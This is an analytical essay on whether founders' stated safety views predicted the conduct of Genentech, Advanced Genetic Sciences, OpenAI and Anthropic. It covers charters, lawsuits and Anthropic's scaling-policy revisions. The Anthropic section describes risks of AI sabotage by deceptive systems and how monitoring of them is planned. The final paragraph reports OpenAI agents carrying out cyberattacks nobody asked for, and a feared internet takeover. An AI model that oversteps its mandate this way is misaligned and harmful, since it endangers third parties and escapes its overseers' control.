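Boyer's laboratory got bacteria to make somatostatin in 1977. It soon emerged that nobody had filed the memorandum the guidelines required with the university's review committee. Nobody had sent it to NIH either, on the grounds that Genentech had paid for the work by contract. William Rutter, a senior colleague at UCSF, blamed sloppy paperwork.

In a more serious case, Rutter's own research group, which was not part of Genentech, had cloned the insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The group then destroyed the clones and started again with a different carrier. Senators questioned both men in November 1977, and the chairman warned them that they would be responsible if new laws were imposed on all their peers.

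A missing form is a small offense, and Boyer may not have handled the forms himself. But no one would have predicted this kind of lapse from his signature on the letter.

The contract was a weak excuse in any case, at least under the later rules. According to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1981), a report for Congress, an institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in its privately funded projects too. Genentech did its first experiments through UCSF and City of Hope, a medical center near Los Angeles. A company that relied on university laboratories was therefore less free of the guidelines than one with its own laboratories.

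Companies faced a different restriction when they moved from experiments to production. Under the guidelines, they needed NIH's permission to grow more than ten liters of culture, and new permission for each further increase. Many industry representatives considered the repeat approvals unnecessary and burdensome, but by 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment had found no evidence that any company was breaking the guidelines.

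That finding covers the whole industry, so it shows only that nobody had caught Genentech exceeding the limit. Companies faced little scrutiny. NIH could not penalize them, its advisers visited factories only to gather information, and applicants could withhold details as trade secrets. Until January 1981 the advisory committee that reviewed the applications had no expert on industrial fermentation. In May 1979 the committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding, but the government kept them voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee was giving its stamp of approval without any authority.

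### Why companies followed voluntary rules

Boyer's convictions can't explain why companies without such a founder behaved the same way as Genentech, though they may have made Genentech more careful. A trade-magazine article on drug companies, attached to Fornell's *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), reported that every company its reporters contacted claimed to be following the guidelines voluntarily. The companies had a reason to say so while legislators were drafting laws. But if the claims were true, a forecaster could have predicted Genentech's compliance without knowing about the 1974 letter.

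Fear of legislation explains the similarity better. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and Cambridge, Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York held local hearings. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the threat of legislation among companies' reasons to comply with the guidelines, and Boyer had heard that threat in person. The office also thought that if an accident led to a lawsuit, the court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of care.

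But legislators became less enthusiastic during those same two years, and there were still no known violations, perhaps partly because the guidelines had become easy to follow. By 1981 researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels. The rules for large cultures resembled what drug companies already did to avoid contaminating their products. Genentech's compliance therefore doesn't show what its founders would have done if caution had meant losing the race to produce insulin.

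Genentech also needed other people's trust. It could not afford to develop and sell insulin alone, so it turned the product over to Eli Lilly, which dominated the North American market. Kiley says the deal was meant partly to "validate the company". Genentech depended on university scientists as well, and in October 1980 it sold shares to the public. A safety scandal could have scared off Lilly, the scientists or the investors.

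Genentech's leaders could want legitimacy without wanting the public controversy to end. Kiley believes the controversy made many large drug companies hold back, which left Genentech some "low-hanging fruit". A start-up could profit from public fear as long as it was not itself caught breaking the rules. Kiley recalls that he mainly wanted patents from the government. He filed a brief in the Supreme Court case over whether anyone could patent altered microorganisms.

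Fear of legislation and the wish for legitimacy both gave Genentech reason to comply, so it is hard to separate their effects. Either motive is enough to explain the company's conduct without considering what Boyer signed.

### Advanced Genetic Sciences

Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), a small company in Oakland, California, wanted to protect crops from frost. Some bacteria that live on plants produce a protein that ice crystals form around. AGS deleted the gene for that protein and hoped to spray the altered bacteria, called Frostban, on fields. Unlike Genentech, which could keep its bacteria in closed vessels and sell what they made, AGS had to release its bacteria outdoors for them to be useful.

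Regulators were also most cautious about outdoor release. Under the 1976 guidelines, researchers were not supposed to release altered organisms for the time being. By the mid-1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was regulating products like Frostban under its pesticide rules, which were binding. In November 1985 the EPA (1985) gave AGS permits for small field tests.

AGS had already tested the bacteria outdoors by injecting them into trees on its roof. The EPA required companies to notify it before any outdoor test so it could decide whether they needed a permit. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*, one tree had developed a canker, a plant disease, and AGS had left this out of its permit application. In March 1986 the EPA suspended the permit, proposed fines of $20,000 and accused the company of having "knowingly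 falsified" the application. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* later reported a fine of $13,000, so the agency may have settled for less.

Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024) recounts that company officials said they believed the bark had "contained" the bacteria. The EPA replied that bacteria could easily leak out with the sap, and that insects feeding on the sap could spread them. Joseph Bouckaert, the president of AGS, expressed regret but remained confident that the experiments would prove worthwhile. David Jones, the chief financial officer, promised "stricter protocols and controls".

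All these remarks date from after the tests became known, so they can't show whether anyone could have predicted the company's conduct from its leaders' views. The officials may have sincerely believed that the bacteria were contained, but a company facing a fine would have said so either way. If they did believe it, they broke the rule because they judged the danger differently from the EPA, not because they were indifferent to it.

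AGS's conduct is hard to reconcile with the view that outside rules determine what companies do. AGS broke binding rules that carried penalties, while companies subject only to voluntary guidelines apparently followed them. The rules were also a greater burden on AGS, because it wanted to be first to market and could not find out whether Frostban worked in a field without releasing it. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment had worried that newcomers to biotechnology might take shortcuts, because they were starting late and had not lived through the years when legislation seemed inevitable. AGS's conduct is consistent with that concern, though a single company can't confirm it.

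Wanting to look legitimate can also encourage a company to hide problems. AGS wanted the EPA's approval, and a diseased tree would have made its application look worse. If the EPA was right that AGS deliberately left out the canker, the company may have done so to get a permit that would have made it look responsible.

AGS had not consulted officials in Monterey County, where it planned its first field test, and residents persuaded the county's supervisors to block the test. The Los Angeles Times contrasts AGS with another company that asked federal agencies to help design its field tests, briefed local politicians and held town meetings. Outside pressure evidently left company leaders some choice in how openly they dealt with the public. But the more open company may have been no more concerned about the risk than AGS, and may only have wanted to avoid a similar ban.

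The penalty made AGS promise to change, and the company agreed to repeat the tree tests indoors. Other companies noticed too. The head of the industry's main trade group told The Christian Science Monitor that the lesson was "When in doubt, call EPA". But scrutiny had this effect only after the rooftop tests became known.

### A danger that came to look smaller

Experts revised their view of the hazard during these years, which makes the founders' conduct harder to interpret. Fredrickson regretted that the scientists who drafted the first guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. NIH relaxed the rules in 1979 and again in 1980. A founder who backed the moratorium in 1974 and wanted looser rules five years later might have abandoned a principle for profit or responded to the evidence.

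Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the controversy ended because national governments and other interests prevailed, not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. If so, a company that followed the guidelines in 1980 could still have been taking risks that nobody had properly assessed.

Experts' change of opinion about laboratory work also did little to settle how risky it was to release bacteria outdoors. In 1984 a congressional subcommittee reported that federal agencies lacked the expertise to evaluate such releases. AGS broke a rule about notifying the EPA, but that violation doesn't show how dangerous its rooftop test was.

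Genentech and AGS worked in different decades, under different regulators, on products with different risks, and any of these differences could explain why one apparently complied and the other did not. People also remember AGS because it was caught. A fairer comparison would include every company that asked NIH for permission to exceed ten liters after the committee began reviewing such requests in September 1979. Those companies faced the same rule and reviewers, so researchers could check whether those whose founders had warned about the danger disclosed more or scaled up more slowly.

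## OpenAI: several founders and one charter

OpenAI's founders left a much fuller record of their views than Herbert Boyer, who signed one letter about the danger of his field and described his feelings about it only long afterward. They published a founding announcement in 2015 and a Charter in 2018, and a lawsuit between two of them later made many of their private emails public. Researchers can therefore check OpenAI's decisions against what its founders told the public and each other.

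Four of the founders matter most: Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who began as co-chairs; Ilya Sutskever, who directed the research; and Greg Brockman, who was chief technology officer. Musk, who also runs Tesla, left the board in February 2018.

### The announcement and the Charter

In December 2015 OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the full announcement. In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which set out principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both documents contain all four kinds of statement.

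| Kind of statement | 2015 announcement | 2018 Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about danger | Human-level AI could badly damage society if people build or use it incorrectly | A late race to build AGI could leave no time for safety precautions |
| Value judgment | A good outcome for everyone matters more than the institution's own interest | OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity |
| Theory of action | Researchers free of financial obligations can focus better on helping people | OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge, because advocating safety is not enough |
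| Promise | OpenAI will share any patents with the world | OpenAI will stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it |

The most specific safety commitment in either document is the Charter's promise to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not name anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough or close enough, so outsiders would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

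The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to hurry, since a company that must stay at the cutting edge can't fall far behind its competitors. A reader could have predicted either restraint or speed from the Charter.

### Decisions from 2019 to 2025

Anyone relying on the 2015 announcement would have been wrong about OpenAI's first big change. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit's board, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment. The announcement had presented freedom from financial obligations as an advantage, but it had not promised that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit.

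The Charter was a better guide, because in it OpenAI warned that it would need substantial resources and would have to manage conflicts of interest. But the change was already under way when the Charter came out. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of the founders' messages posted on the forum LessWrong, includes an update sent to Musk about two weeks earlier. The update describes Altman working on an investment with a capped return.

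One early safety decision matched the Charter, in which OpenAI had written that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it was not sure how a release would affect society, as Altman recalled in *Our principles* (2026). A reader of the 2015 announcement alone would have expected OpenAI to release the full model immediately.

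Neither founding document mentions products, so neither indicates whether OpenAI would release something like ChatGPT, as it did in November 2022. The 2015 goal of distributing AI as broadly "as is possible safely" is at least compatible with a chatbot for the general public. In a draft of the 2019 announcement of OpenAI LP, however, the company intended to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to make money, but was open to licensing its technology in the meantime.

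In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, then took him back within days. The board could dismiss him because the 2019 structure had put a nonprofit board above the company, and under the Charter the directors' main duty was to humanity. These documents established who had formal authority, but a reader could not have predicted from them who would win if the board used it. According to Piedmont Exedra, three witnesses at the 2026 trial, including a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave testimony suggesting that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

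OpenAI's record on safety research is mixed. Its Charter committed it to "doing the research required to make AGI safe", and in 2023 it acted consistently with that by pledging computing power for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2024 it closed the team that was to do the work. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that it also disbanded a team preparing for AGI at around the same time. The closures fit poorly with the Charter, but they don't strictly break its commitment, because OpenAI could have moved the research to other teams. They also don't show what happened to the pledged computing power.

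The 2025 restructuring turned the business into a public-benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls and partly owns. The founding documents did not mention this arrangement, whereas the 2019 plan had specified that the nonprofit would receive everything the company earned above the investors' caps. The nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the company, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). In Not For Private Gain's *November update*, critics of the restructuring list the promise to stop and assist among the safeguards that survived, but conclude that the nonprofit lost its right to govern any future AGI.

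### OpenAI's defense of its structure and releases

The founding documents were most misleading about money. OpenAI's explanation, in a timeline of its early years, is that its work on the video game Dota 2 in 2017 showed it would need far more computing power than it had imagined, at a cost of billions of dollars. Donations could not cover that. OpenAI had announced in 2015 that its backers would give $1 billion, and Musk had told Brockman privately that he would pay whatever the others did not. Musk later testified that he gave roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

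OpenAI argues that it changed its structure to keep its mission achievable. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) values the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, which would make the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world. In a separate statement on the restructuring, OpenAI said the new corporation's governing documents would require the mission to guide all safety decisions.

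OpenAI did need money. In December 2018 Musk told the others that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Founders who sincerely cared about the mission could have decided to take investors' money, but the same reasoning would justify almost any structure that raised enough. OpenAI has used the same mission to defend a charity, a company with capped profits and a public-benefit corporation, so knowing the mission would not have helped anyone predict which structure came next.

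In *Our principles*, Altman defends the releases with a theory he calls iterative deployment. He argues that society has to deal with each new level of AI in turn and can't learn to do that while the technology stays in a laboratory. He traces the idea to the worry over GPT-2, which he now considers misplaced. He adds that iterative deployment is not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

This theory helps predict OpenAI's behavior, since a company that holds it will usually release a model and watch what happens. But the founders had not worked it out when they wrote the 2015 announcement. The theory also depends on early mistakes being small enough to correct. GPT-2 caused little harm, but that is weak evidence about the risk from a model that could help someone make a new pathogen, a danger Altman raises in the same essay.

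### What the founders told each other

The founders expressed concern about safety in private as well as in public. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". That November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and he wanted researchers' contracts to refer to the rule. The public announcement three weeks later contained nothing so specific.

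Some private beliefs were more optimistic than the public ones. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was on track to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. The Charter, published a few months later, contains no such forecast. A founder who expects to solve safety soon has less reason to slow down, so this belief would have been useful to know when predicting OpenAI's safety decisions.

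The emails also discuss competition more openly than the announcement, which didn't name Google or describe a race. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Anyone who had read that email would have been less surprised by how hard OpenAI later competed.

In the same message, Altman wrote that the new organization would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. In 2023 he asked Congress to regulate AI. But Lovely notes that Altman also lobbied over the European Union's AI law and threatened to leave the EU if its rules became too onerous, a threat he quickly withdrew. Days before his dismissal, Altman told an audience that current models did not need heavy regulation.

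The founders' private reasons for openness differed from their public ones. The announcement strongly encouraged researchers to publish. Three weeks later Sutskever wrote to the other three that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". By March 2016 Brockman was preparing to tell *Wired* magazine that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and the Charter later made a similar point. The public therefore heard the safety argument for secrecy, but not that openness was also a way to attract staff.

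OpenAI's founders spent most of 2017 discussing money and control. Musk wanted more than half the shares in a new for-profit company and initial control of it. In September, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to him and Altman that they had not objected earlier because the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" had influenced them. The admission embarrassed them, so it is strong evidence that money influenced two of the founders less than two years after they announced that their research would be free from its influence.

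Brockman also kept a journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote the question in its title days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. In November 2017 he wrote that the founders could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie".

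Musk's side presented that entry as evidence of a plan to deceive him. OpenAI published a longer extract and argued that Brockman was explaining why he should not make a promise he might break. The context partly supports OpenAI, since Musk was then demanding a commitment to the nonprofit that, by OpenAI's account, Brockman and Sutskever never gave. But in the same entry Brockman predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also thought it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

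Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively. In a court filing, they cited the wish he expressed on a call for OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The notes of the call show that he was discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation. Lawyers chose many of these documents to support their case, so even private papers need to be read in full.

### What the jury decided

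Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust (a legal duty to use donations for the charity's purpose) and of enriching themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, of helping them. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the evidence from Brockman's journal when she refused to decide the case without a trial.

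On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The ground was the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two to sue over unjust enrichment. He filed on August 5, 2024, so OpenAI argued that the harm behind the first claim had occurred before August 5, 2021, and the harm behind the second before August 5, 2022, as The American Bazaar reported. Musk's lawyers argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its caps on profit. OpenAI replied that his direct donations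 had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

Chakraborty describes the verdict form in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. The jurors answered one question about the deadline for each of the two claims, then skipped everything else, as instructed on the form. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft had helped, or rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk's own misconduct should defeat his case.

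William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said afterward that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". His claim goes well beyond the jury's two answers on the verdict form. Musk's lawyers, who plan to appeal, could likewise say that the evidence of a breach was strong, because no one had ruled on it. The verdict was not a judgment on OpenAI's safety record either. Before testimony began, the judge warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*.

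*Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that the jury must have concluded that, before the deadlines began to run, Musk knew, or with reasonable diligence should have known, that he had grounds to sue. If so, an attentive forecaster could have seen well before ChatGPT came out that OpenAI was moving away from its original structure.

### One mission, four founders

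All four founders feared that one person or company would control AGI. In 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI to prevent this. The next year, he proposed that he should "unequivocally have initial control" of the new company, though he expected to lose it quickly as the board grew. The same fear led Sutskever and Brockman to oppose his proposal. They told Musk that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

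They also had doubts about Altman, writing that they didn't understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and asking whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Eighteen months later he sent Musk the announcement of OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company.

The four also disagreed about what to do once the talks failed. In November 2017 Brockman recorded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission, although Sutskever had said he could be happy in a nonprofit. By Brockman's account, Altman mainly wanted to keep the two of them motivated. Musk decided that OpenAI had a chance against Google only with Tesla's money, and he later founded a competitor, xAI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*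 (2026), Savitt implied at the trial that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Savitt was paid to argue against Musk, but the 2017 emails do show Musk objecting to other people's control of AGI while seeking it for himself.

In 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed on a mission but not on how to carry it out. Averaging their opinions would not have helped a forecaster predict the next decisions, because those depended on which founders stayed and who had authority. Employees also disagreed, and some eventually left to start Anthropic.

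The Charter hid much of this disagreement. Altman emailed Musk a draft on April 2, 2018, and Musk, who had already left the board, replied within an hour that it "sounds fine". He could approve it easily because it did not mention who should own or run OpenAI, the question that had divided the founders. People who write a joint statement tend to leave out what they can't agree on, so the gaps may show what a company is likely to split over.

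After Musk left, Altman's views deserved more weight than the others', but he sounded less alarmed in public than he had in his 2015 blog post. In what may have been his last interview before his dismissal in 2023, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and the only risk he named in a September 2024 essay was to jobs. He brought up dangerous models again in his 2026 principles but left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. He wrote instead that OpenAI might need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, with the promise included.

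## Anthropic: a belief that supports both caution and speed

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, and they responded by starting another company to build it. Two years later, the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that powerful AI may be catastrophic and will probably arrive soon, whoever builds it. It also argued that researchers can learn to make AI safe only by working on the most advanced models, called frontier models, so cautious developers should build them too.

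### The founders' argument

The forecast that powerful AI was coming rested largely on "scaling laws", which several of the future founders worked out in 2019. These laws describe how AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. It still had plenty of room to grow, because training one of these models cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope.

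These trends don't show that AI would have arrived as quickly without the people describing them, who had also led the work on the language model GPT-3. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak objects that the document did not discuss how the company's actions would affect other laboratories. As one precaution, the founders left most of their research on making models more capable unpublished. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" but argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a reason for someone in a democracy to build it, but OpenAI and Google were already doing so. The case for Anthropic building it too depends on Anthropic being more careful than those companies, or making them more careful.

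The founders gave two reasons to expect danger. People may be unable to supervise systems as capable as themselves, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress could also disrupt societies and start races in which companies or governments deploy untrustworthy systems. The founders were unsure how hard it would be to make AI safe. They thought existing safety methods might already be almost good enough, or that the problem might have no solution, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI.

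Some critics think the same danger means nobody should be building this technology now. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down. Amodei replies that the risk depends on how carefully companies build and test their models, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

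It is also unclear what would persuade Anthropic to stop. The founders warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created". If they were right, the evidence for stopping might come only after the company had built a system it should not have built.

The founders say safety researchers need frontier models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety techniques work only on large models. But researchers can study a frontier model without owning one, and in September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In 2023 the founders answered this objection by saying that research isn't enough, because someone also has to build an organization that can quickly put the latest findings into real systems.

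Such an organization needs a lot of money, and Matuschak also objects that founders, funders and employees will all "face enormous net incentives to accelerate". Amodei's answer is the race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. Williams and Freund provide some support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, where they count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks. Anthropic can't take all the credit, since governments also pressed companies for such frameworks at the Seoul summit.

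### Early decisions

The argument can justify either a delay or a release. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave safety researchers working with models far behind the frontier. A forecaster who knew only this could not have predicted whether the company would release its next model.

Anthropic's handling of its first Claude model suggests that the company holds back when it is ahead and releases when others have caught up. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Waiting probably put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it gave up a chance to be first and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But the explanation for the delay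 comes from Anthropic and dates from after the decision, and a small start-up may have had other reasons not to launch a product.

The founders also left OpenAI before the 2023 document, so nobody could have used it to predict their departure. Still, the argument helps explain why they started a competitor. People who thought safety research needed frontier models, and distrusted the company where they had access to them, had a reason to start one, whereas people who only feared AI might have moved to a university or campaigned against it.

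The 2023 document did let readers predict one decision. Anthropic wrote that it planned to commit soon to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to make its commitments clear enough for outsiders to check. Six months later, on September 19, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The scaling policy before 2026

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were. Each higher level required stronger protections against misuse and against theft of the model. If Anthropic could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause training and release.

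Anthropic revised the details three times over the next two years but kept the pause commitment. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a broader requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had left staff too little time for better testing. In March 2025 it added thresholds, including one for helping state weapons programs, and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. That May it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

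The commitment always had an exception, in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

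### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each of four dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

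| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones | Show that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to the likeliest routes and advise policymakers | Show the same even for well-funded attackers |
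| Sabotage by an AI system with wide access and some ability to deceive | Report on the system's abilities and behavior, and on how the company monitors it | Show that the system will not commit sabotage that makes catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed reports | Show that states, insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause catastrophe |

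Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, but it weakened its promises about future ones. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model now appears only among the recommendations.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good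 as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Two additions partly replace the pause commitment. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment and other safety work and grades itself on them, but it says they are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In the report, it must assess the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the independent trust must approve the report. An outside review is required only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

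### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say it did, and they have good grounds, because Anthropic's own summary of the October 2024 revision still called the policy a "commitment". The escape clause weakens the charge, because a careful reader could have seen that the commitment had limits. But Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct people who thought so.

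Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each company would accept a restriction if all the others did but would lose by accepting it alone. If a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The world might then be less safe than if it had continued.

The reasoning is sound if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals and its pause doesn't persuade any of them to stop. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but note that a pause could also have been a credible warning that prompted others to act. Anthropic acted before finding out whether a pause would have that effect. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and the existing escape clause would have covered much of that situation if it had.

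Anthropic also faced competition when it made the promise in 2023, so competition can't fully explain why it withdrew the promise in 2026. The prospect of rules for everyone may have changed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, thought that sufficient regulation did not look likely. He also said that the highest security standards were not yet achievable.

Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged candor. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

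Williams and Freund wrote their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), though the views are their own. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the new reports, especially on internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them.

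They still worried that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework" and that competitors might weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. That budget would have left Anthropic free to keep up with its rivals, so the collective-action argument is a weak excuse for omitting it.

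### Limits on military use

Amodei's views were a better guide to what Anthropic would refuse the military. In January 2026, he published an essay urging great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance technology, even in democracies (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic refused to allow those two uses in its dispute with the government the following month, so his stated view closely matched the specifics of the company's decision. The company may already have been negotiating with the government when the essay came out, in which case Amodei was partly announcing a position it had already taken.

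Anthropic allowed other military work and sought defense contracts. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which is a reason to supply a democratic army. Someone who knew only that the founders feared AI might have expected the company to avoid the military altogether. The two refusals are stronger evidence of belief than the essay, because they put the company's government business at risk.

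### A threshold met and a call to slow down

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the nonprofit METR, after reviewing internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

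Under the previous policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has no such requirement, and its plan for automated research calls for security work, monitoring and reviewed reports rather than a pause. Anthropic's willingness to declare the threshold met based on expected progress fits its claim that the old rules discouraged candor, but the declaration also committed the company to less than it would have under the old policy. The remaining promise to delay applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

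By then Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In 2024 he had said that slowing down was the last thing he wanted, but in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

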